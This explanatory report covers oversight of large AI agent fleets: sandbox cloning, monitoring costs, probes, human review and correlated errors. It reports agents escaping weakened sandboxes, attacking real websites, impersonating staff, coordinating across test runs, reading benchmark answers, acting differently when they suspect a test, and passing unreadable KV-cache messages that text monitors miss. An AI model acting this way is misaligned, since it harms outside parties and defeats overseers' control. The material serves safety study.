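A clone resumes with everything the original had in memory, including data that should be unique. The most dangerous example is the stored state from which programs compute random numbers, because two clones with the same state can produce the same encryption key or login token. Linux can reseed its own random number generator if the monitor signals that the machine is a copy. A program that keeps a separate generator in memory may miss the signal, so the operator has to restart it or give it a new seed.

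Clones also inherit the original's network address, machine name and clock. Two machines with the same address receive each other's traffic, and a clock that stopped last week can make an expired certificate look valid. Duplicate names are a problem for oversight in particular, because if 1,000 clones write logs under one machine name, an investigator can't tell which agent deleted a file.

Credentials need the most care. An operator should take the snapshot before any password or token enters the machine, then give each clone its own credentials after it starts. Deleting a password file just before the snapshot isn't enough, because a program may still have the password in memory.

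### How many sandboxes fit on a server

If a server has R gigabytes of memory and C processor cores, and a sandbox needs r gigabytes and an average of c cores, the server can run about

min(R/r, C/c)

sandboxes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, 512 sandboxes took up 5% of a server's memory, so memory alone would allow about 10,000. But if that server had 128 cores, each of the 10,000 sandboxes could use only 1.3% of a core on average. That may be enough for agents that mostly read files and wait for the model.

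Coding agents need more processor time. vLLM's DeepSeek sessions made about 100 model calls an hour, and the median pause between calls in AgentX was 3.84 seconds. If a tool kept one core busy throughout each pause, a session would use about 384 seconds an hour, or 11% of a core. At that rate, 128 cores could support at most 1,200 sessions, while 1,200 clones like those in the 5% example would need only 122 gigabytes of memory.

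This estimate is rough because the median leaves out the effect of long test runs, and a large build can use many cores at once. If each pause kept eight cores busy, the same server could run only 150 sessions. Even so, processors seem likely to become the bottleneck well before memory for agents that compile and test a lot.

Clones that start the same task together may also run their tests at the same time. The operator can queue the tests, but then the agents wait longer, and their KV caches either occupy HBM or have to move to slower memory. Saving on ordinary processors can therefore waste capacity on the AI chips, which cost far more.

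### One mistake in every copy

Cloning also copies configuration errors. If an engineer leaves an administrator's password in the machine before freezing it, every clone contains that password. Suppose the chance that any one agent finds and uses it is 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

if they act independently. Agents with the same model and similar tasks probably don't, so in practice there may be no misuse at all or a lot of it at once.

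A case from July 2026 shows how one error can affect several companies. The company Irregular ran security tests in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. One target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the test. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, describes this as a configuration error and not a sophisticated escape. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces later disclosures by Irregular's other customers to the same test scenario.

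Running many copies also exposes behaviour that would probably not appear in a single run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. At that average rate, a single run would have had a 92% chance of including no such action. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

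In September, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a training sandbox. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the model used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off within minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

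Agents in a test can affect people who have nothing to do with it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's live website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but got no private data. Epoch AI could protect its own site but had no control over the sandboxes the agents came from.

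Better isolation between the sandbox and the host matters because models can also find flaws in the sandbox software, though it would not have closed the network gaps in the Irregular and OpenAI cases. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. The company rates the incident as low in severity.

### How often models leave a weakened sandbox

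Anthropic has also measured how often its models use such opportunities. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
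|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement on the same kind of test. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 probably means nothing, since reliably distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

The breakout rate during ordinary work could be lower or higher than these percentages. The testers weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the models had openings that a well-configured system shouldn't have. Each percentage is also a share of test scenarios, and a real fleet may rarely encounter similar situations. But the real rate could be higher if a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test. Mythos 5.2's output raised the possibility of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use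 harder to predict.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's replies. These actions served the user's task, not a goal of the model's own. The figure covers a different model and different behaviour, so dividing 3.1% by 0.01% would be meaningless. Even a rate that low matters in a large fleet. At 100 replies per session-hour, 1,000 agents produce 100,000 replies an hour, so a rate of 0.01% would mean ten replies with unwanted actions every hour.

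### Closing the gaps

The basic network fix is to block all outgoing traffic by default and allow only the destinations a task needs. Even a short list of allowed destinations can allow too much. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi K3 in which the operator blocked most of the web but allowed GitHub so that the sandbox could maintain its software packages. The benchmark's repository was also on GitHub, and the model downloaded it and read the answers. An internal server with copies of the required packages would have supplied them without giving the model access to the rest of GitHub.

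OpenAI has gone further for its own research. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation, so that one failed barrier doesn't let a model reach the internet. Such a change can be slow. After an earlier incident in which its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It had to check each workload separately before restarting it, and reports great cost and delays. Customers' agents often need live websites to do their jobs, so operators can't simply take them offline.

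The safest way to give agents credentials is to issue each instance its own short-lived token. When a clone starts, a service outside the sandbox confirms which instance it is and issues a token that works for, say, one repository and 15 minutes. It is safer still if a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token and adds it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. If one of 1,000 agents misbehaves, the operator can cancel its token without interrupting the others, and the logs show which instance made each request. Renewing 1,000 tokens every 15 minutes takes only about one request a second. An agent can still misuse its access while the token is valid, so the token should permit no more than the task requires. The service that issues the tokens also needs strong protection, because anyone who controls it can obtain any agent's access.

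The operator can correct a fault in the original machine once, and every new clone will have the correction. But the operator has to take a new snapshot as well as update the files on disk. Otherwise each clone resumes with the old, faulty program still in memory. Clones that are already running keep the fault until the operator patches or replaces them. If the snapshot contained a password, the operator also has to cancel that password at the service that accepts it, because replacing the clones doesn't remove any copies an agent may have made elsewhere.

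## Monitoring when agents are cheap and reviewers are not

Sandboxes and short-lived tokens limit what an agent can reach, but an operator still has to notice when an agent misuses the access it has. A developer with one agent can read what it does, but an operator with 100,000 needs software to pick out suspicious actions and people to check them.

### False alarms and the people who check them

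Suppose each of the 100,000 agents takes 60 actions an hour, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The agents take 6 million actions an hour, so the monitor raises about 6,000 false alarms. If one person can check 20 alarms an hour, this occupies 300 people. In general, the number of reviewers on duty is

Nae/r

where N is the number of agents, a the actions each takes per hour, e the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and r the number of alarms a reviewer can check per hour. Agents can work around the clock, so the operator has to employ 4.2 full-time people for every reviewer on duty:

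| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per hour | Reviewers on duty | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 3,000 | 12,600 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 300 | 1,260 |
| 0.01% | 600 | 30 | 126 |
| 0.001% | 60 | 3 | 13 |

At $40 an hour each, 300 reviewers cost $12,000 an hour. The hardware for 100,000 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs slightly less, $11,000 an hour, at vLLM's figure of 11 cents per session per hour. An operator who wants ten times as many agents without hiring more reviewers has to cut the error rate to a tenth of its current level.

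Real problems would also be rare among the alarms. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agents take 60 harmful actions an hour. Even if the monitor catches all of them, reviewers get a hundred false alarms for every real one.

A second automated check can remove most false alarms before they reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for coding agents. The agents can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check. For any other action, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step.

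On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full system 0.4%, so the second stage dismissed about 95% of the false alarms. It also dismissed some real alarms. On a set of 52 actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If a second stage dismissed the same share of the 6,000 alarms in the example, about 280 would remain, enough to occupy 14 reviewers.

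Most of Anthropic's alarms don't need a reviewer. When the monitor blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The harness involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. At 60 actions an hour and a false refusal rate of 0.4%, an agent would get one about every four hours, so it would take more than three days to reach 20 by chance. This works only for actions the monitor can stop in advance, so someone still has to investigate if a file has already leaked.

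### What a sample can and can't catch

Operators can also have people check a sample. If they check a fraction f of all cases, and a reviewer recognises a bad case with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k independent bad cases is

1 − (1 − fd)^k

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gives a value for d. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. With these two values, the formula gives:

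| Share checked, and by whom | 1 bad case | 10 bad cases | 100 bad cases | 1,000 bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, people | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% | 74% |
| 1%, classifier | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 10%, people | 1.4% | 13% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 100%, people | 14% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small sample will therefore almost certainly miss a single catastrophic action, but it can reveal a fault that many agents share. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one action in 10,000, the classifier has to check about 34,000 randomly chosen actions, whether the operator runs 1,000 agents or 100,000. People with the testers' detection rate would have to check about 220,000 actions, which would take 11,000 hours at 20 actions an hour.

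The formula overstates the chance when bad cases are not independent, for example when copies of one model all make the same mistake and the reviewer tends to overlook it.

### What an automated monitor costs

Automated monitoring need not fall behind as agents get cheaper, because monitors benefit from the same savings. A server can process many checks in one batch and cache the monitor's instructions for all of them. If the monitor's prompt ends with the agent's history, the server can also cache that history and process only what the agent has added since the last check.

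The median coding step in Zhu and colleagues' sessions costs about 7 cents at Opus prices. The table compares this with the cost of a monitor that reads the agent's whole history and answers with a single token:

| Monitor | Cost relative to the agent |
|---|---|
| Same price per token, after every step | 94% |
| Same price, after every step, in one session out of ten | 9% |
| Same price, after every tenth step | 16% |
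| A fifth of the price, after every step | 19% |
| A fifth of the price, after every tenth step | 3% |

Without caching, the monitor in the first row would cost almost nine times as much as the agent. A monitor that checks only every tenth step costs much less, but it may not read a harmful action until nine steps after it happens.

A monitor probably uses less of the chip's time than these list prices suggest, because it writes only one token per check while the agent writes 214 per step. However, if both run on the same kind of model, the monitor's cache for the full history takes up as much memory as the agent's. A monitor that reads less needs a smaller cache. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, mainly to keep the agent's explanations, or instructions hidden in a web page, from influencing the verdict.

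Companies report costs within the table's range. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, summarises Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the computing cost by 23.7%. In August 2026, OpenAI put the cost of its expanded monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all use of its Astra model, as well as training and tests with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors all of outside customers' tool-using work with Astra.

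If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running one agent, it should add roughly 20% to the cost of running a million. An operator may still decide not to pay for it, but growth in the fleet does not by itself make full automated coverage unaffordable. At the rates above, a human check costs $2, about 150 times as much as a check by the cheaper monitor when it runs after every step.

### Classifiers that read activations

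An operator can reduce the cost further by reusing calculations that the agent's model has already made. As the model processes a token, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. A small classifier called a probe can use these numbers, without processing the text again, to estimate things such as whether the user is planning a cyberattack.

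*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google now uses on its Gemini models. The best probes did about as well as a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers got even better results by using the probe alone for clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

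Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which matters for agents with histories of 100,000 tokens. If a probe averages its scores over the whole context, a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens may barely raise the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest scores instead. They tested these probes only on users' input, and the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

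Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on long agent sessions, including the agents' replies and tool calls. They divided the sessions into short passages and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless, so the probe learned where in a session the harm occurs. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with 501 billion in Beam, the model it monitors. It keeps a small running memory and updates it with every token, so its work per token doesn't grow as the context gets longer.

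The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set full of difficult cases. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting and 0.09% at a stricter one. If 100,000 such sessions ran at once and each lasted an hour, that would be 560 or 90 false alarms an hour. At 12 minutes per review, they would occupy 112 or 18 people. In a separate test with single harmful requests, the stricter setting caught 67.6% instead of 78.7%.

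To measure how much the probe reduced output, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four B300 chips with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8%. When the probe ran on a fifth chip, total output fell by 0.6%, but output per chip fell by about 20%, so the extra chip makes sense only if speed matters more than cost or several servers can share it.

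Probes also benefit from the agents' batching. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes inside vLLM and matches each row of a batched calculation to the right agent. A probe can stop a request before the next token or run in the background without delaying the reply. The operator also has to decide whether an agent can continue if its probe takes too long. If it can, an overloaded server could leave many agents unmonitored when the operator is running the most of them.

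A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Alfano and colleagues' probe detects users who want help with cyberattacks, so it might miss an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a repository while trying to be helpful, which is the kind of action Anthropic's two-stage classifier is meant to stop. Covering both would take more training data or a second monitor.

### How people review agents

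Better chips and caches don't increase the number of alarms a person can check, and people check less carefully as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 20 checks an hour, a reviewer would reach 50 after two and a half hours.

Anthropic published these results to justify making its classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People who know a monitor has flagged an action may also look more closely than testers clicking through routine requests. Still, the classifier missed only six of the 143 commands the testers caught. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

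For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never went out of their way to read an agent's reasoning while it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand and reviewed the code afterwards. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave their agents small tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and all of them used the agents of mid-2025, so the study can't show how common the habit is or how people supervise the longer tasks that agents do now.

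Instructions and permission rules scale well because an operator can write them once for every agent, but reviewing finished work doesn't. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when an agent had written it, and had to review it again after each correction. The developers saved time by treating passed tests as proof that the code was right, or the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done.

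People seem to review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of this gap may arise because plans need changes more often. An operator could still ask people to approve one plan per task and leave the individual actions to software, which would have to check that the agent follows the plan.

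In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who approve a stream of mostly correct actions stop paying attention. They also lose practice in the work itself, so they are least able to step in when something unusual goes wrong. If developers train models on these careless approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries instead of ones that invite scrutiny.

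They answer three objections:

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree that these help, but tired people rarely study explanations, and the explanations can be wrong.
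- Better-aligned models may need no supervision. They answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on human ratings depends on the same tired people.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Some of the evidence for skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. It is still unknown whether people adapt over months, and observing a single session can't settle this.

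Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include breaks, rotating duties, and having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. These take time. If they halve the number of alarms a reviewer can check, the operator needs twice as many reviewers. Another remedy is to plant known errors among the cases, which takes little time and measures d directly. If reviewers find 40 of 100 planted errors, the operator can estimate d at about 0.4, provided real errors are about as hard to spot.

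### Patterns across many agents

Reviewers can handle more agents if software groups alarms that have the same cause. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 runs of an early version of an auditing system on invented company documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and fixed rules sent the 243 most severe, or 2.3%, to people.

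The filter was less efficient than it looks, because 220 of the 243 findings it sent to people were false alarms with a single cause. The test software had counted hidden files as missing documents in every run. Another 10,057 findings, which people didn't get, also had a single cause, a program that treated every document as an invoice. If the rules had grouped these two sets, a person could have checked one example from each and all 176 remaining findings, which is less work than checking the 243.

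The filter also failed to find errors that the researchers had planted. In 100 pairs of runs, one with clean documents and one with a planted error, the monitors' findings were indistinguishable because the system's own faults hid the planted errors. A low share of cases sent to people is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the operator also knows what the monitors miss.

The 23 other severe findings came from a monitor that compares each run with all the others. For a measure such as the share of a form that the system filled in, it calculates

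z = (x − m)/s

where x is the run's value, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the other runs. It flags a run that falls more than two standard deviations below the average. No reviewer could do this with a single transcript, because it doesn't show what is normal. But if the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal runs fall that far below the average by chance. That would be 2,300 false alarms among 100,000 sessions for each measure, so a large fleet needs a stricter limit. At four standard deviations, chance alone would flag about three.

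Comparing agents can also reveal harm that is spread over many of them. If 1,000 agents each request 50 pages from the same small website within an hour, each transcript looks like ordinary research, but the website gets 50,000 requests. A program that counts requests by destination would detect this immediately, using very little compute.

Larger fleets make some changes easier to detect. Suppose one session in 1,000 normally turns off a log. In 100,000 independent sessions, the operator should expect about 100 cases, give or take 10. If a faulty update raises the number to 150, the increase is obvious, even though each case may have an innocent explanation. With 1,000 sessions, the same update would raise the expected number from 1 to 1.5, which is too small a change to notice.

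An operator can make such comparisons only for its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, failures can appear in the population of agents as a whole, and no single organisation can correct them. If the 1,000 agents in the example belonged to 1,000 companies, only the website's owner would see the full number of requests.

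Even within one company, a transcript can leave out who authorised a task. When a lead agent starts a subagent, the lead agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so a monitor that reads only the subagent's transcript may conclude that the user asked for everything in those instructions. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over, then reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the lead agent.

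### Messages that leave no text

All of these methods except probes need a readable record, but agents don't have to communicate in text. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that an agent can pass its KV cache to another agent if their models have the same architecture. The second agent then continues from the first one's internal state without reading a message. *KVMARK* reports that this has improved accuracy in mathematics and programming without retraining.

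It can also save computing time. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that text is readable and works between different models, but one agent has to write it and the other has to process it again.

When a hundred subagents share one cache of a common history, the text of that history is still in the log. But if an agent reasons without writing tokens and passes on only its internal state, there is no text record of its reasoning. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) mentions a system, LatentMAS, that does both. *LCGuard* (2026) notes that safety checks on teams of agents usually examine their outputs or tool actions, so they don't limit what agents pass to each other through caches.

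Storing the caches for later inspection would be expensive. On Kimi K2.5, 10,000 tokens of context take about 40 kilobytes as text and about 0.4 gigabytes as a cache. If 100,000 agents each handed over one such cache an hour, the operator would store about 38 terabytes an hour instead of 4 gigabytes of text. A person couldn't read the stored caches. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that breaks when someone alters a cache, which protects against tampering but doesn't reveal what the cache means.

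Systems in which agents exchange caches are research designs, and commercial coding agents still write text. But text can also become less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that checks tool calls would still work in either case, because an agent has to use a tool to delete a file or send data to a website. An operator who lets agents exchange caches can require this check before every consequential action, but will find it harder to determine afterwards which agent the idea for an action came from.

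## When every agent has the same weights: shared errors and group behaviour

A large fleet makes more mistakes than a single agent because it does more tasks. If its agents have the same weights, they also tend to make the same mistakes. This affects how many mistakes happen at once and how well the agents can check each other, but not the average number.

### Expected cases and clusters

If a behaviour has probability p per task, the expected number of cases in N tasks is Np, whether or not the agents err together. Correlation affects how the cases cluster. Suppose 1,000 agents each handle one request a day and have a 1% chance of getting it wrong, so the operator should expect ten errors a day. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, the standard deviation of the daily number is

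√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r))

For independent agents, the standard deviation is about 3, so almost every day has between 1 and 20 errors. With r = 0.1, it is about 32. The average is still ten and the number of errors can't fall below zero, so most days have few errors or none, and an occasional day has a hundred or more. If r were 1, all 1,000 agents would fail together on one day in a hundred and none would fail on the other days. Two months could easily pass without an error before all the agents failed.

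### What a thousand opinions are worth

Some operators give many agents the same question and take the average or the most common answer. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how much correlation reduces the benefit. The average of N answers has (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance of one answer, compared with 1/N if the answers are independent. N correlated answers are therefore worth

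N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent judgements, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The number can never exceed 1/r, which is ten in this case.

A vote among copies can also make errors more likely. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as more copies vote, the result approaches the model's most common answer to that question. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%, a single copy is wrong in 60% of cases, a vote of three in 65%, and a vote of 1,000 almost always.

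Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion weights. Increasing the number of voting agents from two to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on five sets of questions. But at least one of the 30 had the right answer 5 to 20 points more often than a single agent did. Extra copies are therefore much more useful when something other than a vote, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the right answer.

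### How often models make the same mistake

In the same experiments, the correlation between copies of one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. Most of the models had to answer before they explained their reasoning, which may have raised the average. It was 0.66 for the two models that reasoned first and 0.81 for the rest.

Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, while Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models were several times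 more correlated than is typical for people:

| Group | Correlation of errors | Independent judgements that nine members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small open model, exam questions | 0.78 on average | 1.2 |
| Models from seven families, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models from three companies, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.6 to 5 |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show that copies and competing models are equally similar.

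Researchers can also use multiple-choice questions to check whether models pick the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

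For oversight, the important case is a monitor that accepts the agent's mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Suppose both shares are 20%. With r = 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs within one model family, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. With r = 0.26, their average for pairs from different families, the figure is 8.2%. If the operator keeps r at 0.36 but finds models that each accept only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%.

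Probes trained on the activations of 15 open models showed little benefit from mixing model families. With one kind of probe, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another kind, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A monitor's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

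An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each judge a claim and its opposite separately, and both models accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. This test misses cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Prompts, sampling and adapters

Giving agents different prompts is the easiest way to vary them, but it often changes their errors very little. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) gave five agents running on one model the roles of different medical specialists. Varying roles and temperature lowered the correlation of their errors only from 0.690 to between 0.648 and 0.677, so the five agents were still equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With most of the models tested, the five agents found more of the correct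 diagnoses than a single agent did, so discussion may help even when errors remain correlated.

The effect of assigned roles on shared errors can depend heavily on the task. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents running the same model checked whether evidence supported a text. The correlation between a sceptic's errors and an advocate's was 0.29 on one dataset and 0.98 on another. An operator who relies on a sceptical reviewer would have to measure this correlation on the fleet's own tasks.

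Raising the temperature makes copies differ more, but it doesn't necessarily improve their joint answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it for a Qwen model, the correlation between copies fell but voting accuracy stayed the same, because the additional answers were spread over different mistakes. On difficult mathematics problems, however, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found almost no correlation between attempts by one model at a temperature of 1.0. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and giving the attempts different prompts lowered the score. Perhaps attempts can diverge more in long reasoning than in a one-word judgement.

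There is less evidence on adapters. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) found that the more training models share before they separate, the less their predictions differ. They infer that LoRA adapters on one base model must be less diverse than separately trained models. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) supports this in models that predict brain activity, where changing an adapter's rank or random seed added little diversity and changing the base model's architecture added more. Neither result shows how much adapters for different roles, such as coding and reviewing, would reduce shared errors.

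Slightly different prompts can help identical agents make different choices when they need to. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent also got a different number, a Gemini model's average rose from 5.04 to 7.25 jobs, and the average for another model, Sol, rose from 6.00 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it got.

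### How one cause reaches many agents

A flaw in the weights is present in every instance from the start, but it may have no effect until a particular kind of task triggers it. The operator can try to block the resulting behaviour with a new instruction or a monitor, but removing the flaw takes further training or a different model.

An error in one agent's context spreads when the agent forks. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains a hidden malicious instruction, and a lead agent reads 50 pages before starting 100 subagents from its full history. There is about a 5% chance that all 100 inherit such an instruction. If each subagent instead reads a different 50 pages, each has about a 5% chance of encountering one. Either way, an average of about five subagents are affected, but the chance that at least one is affected is about 5% with forking and 99% without.

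Forking therefore makes incidents less frequent but much larger. It also lets the operator protect every subagent by checking the lead agent's history once, before the fork. After the fork, the operator has to find all the descendants, and some may have written the false statement into files or summaries, where it remains even if the harness deletes the original.

A bad update to a prompt, adapter or model spreads as fast as the operator installs it. The operator can limit the damage by first trying the update on a small share of sessions. If an update causes harm in one session out of 1,000, a trial on 3% of 100,000 independent sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful session. The trial only helps if someone recognises the harm before the update is installed everywhere.

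Agents can also influence each other through what they leave in shared places. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that continued a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification. It also reports that in AISI's security tests, instances of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Testers who count such runs as independent trials will overestimate how much they have learned.

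### Teams that are less careful than one agent

Dividing work between agents can change their behaviour even if the weights stay the same. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that teams of agents can behave less ethically than one agent on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why.

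In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal. In another task, they built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, and again they couldn't do both.

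Srinivasan and colleagues compared a lone agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, usually with about 30 runs per model and arrangement. The table gives the number of percentage points by which the team did worse on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
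| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer can't predict how a team will do on another task by testing only a single agent, or by testing a team on only one task.

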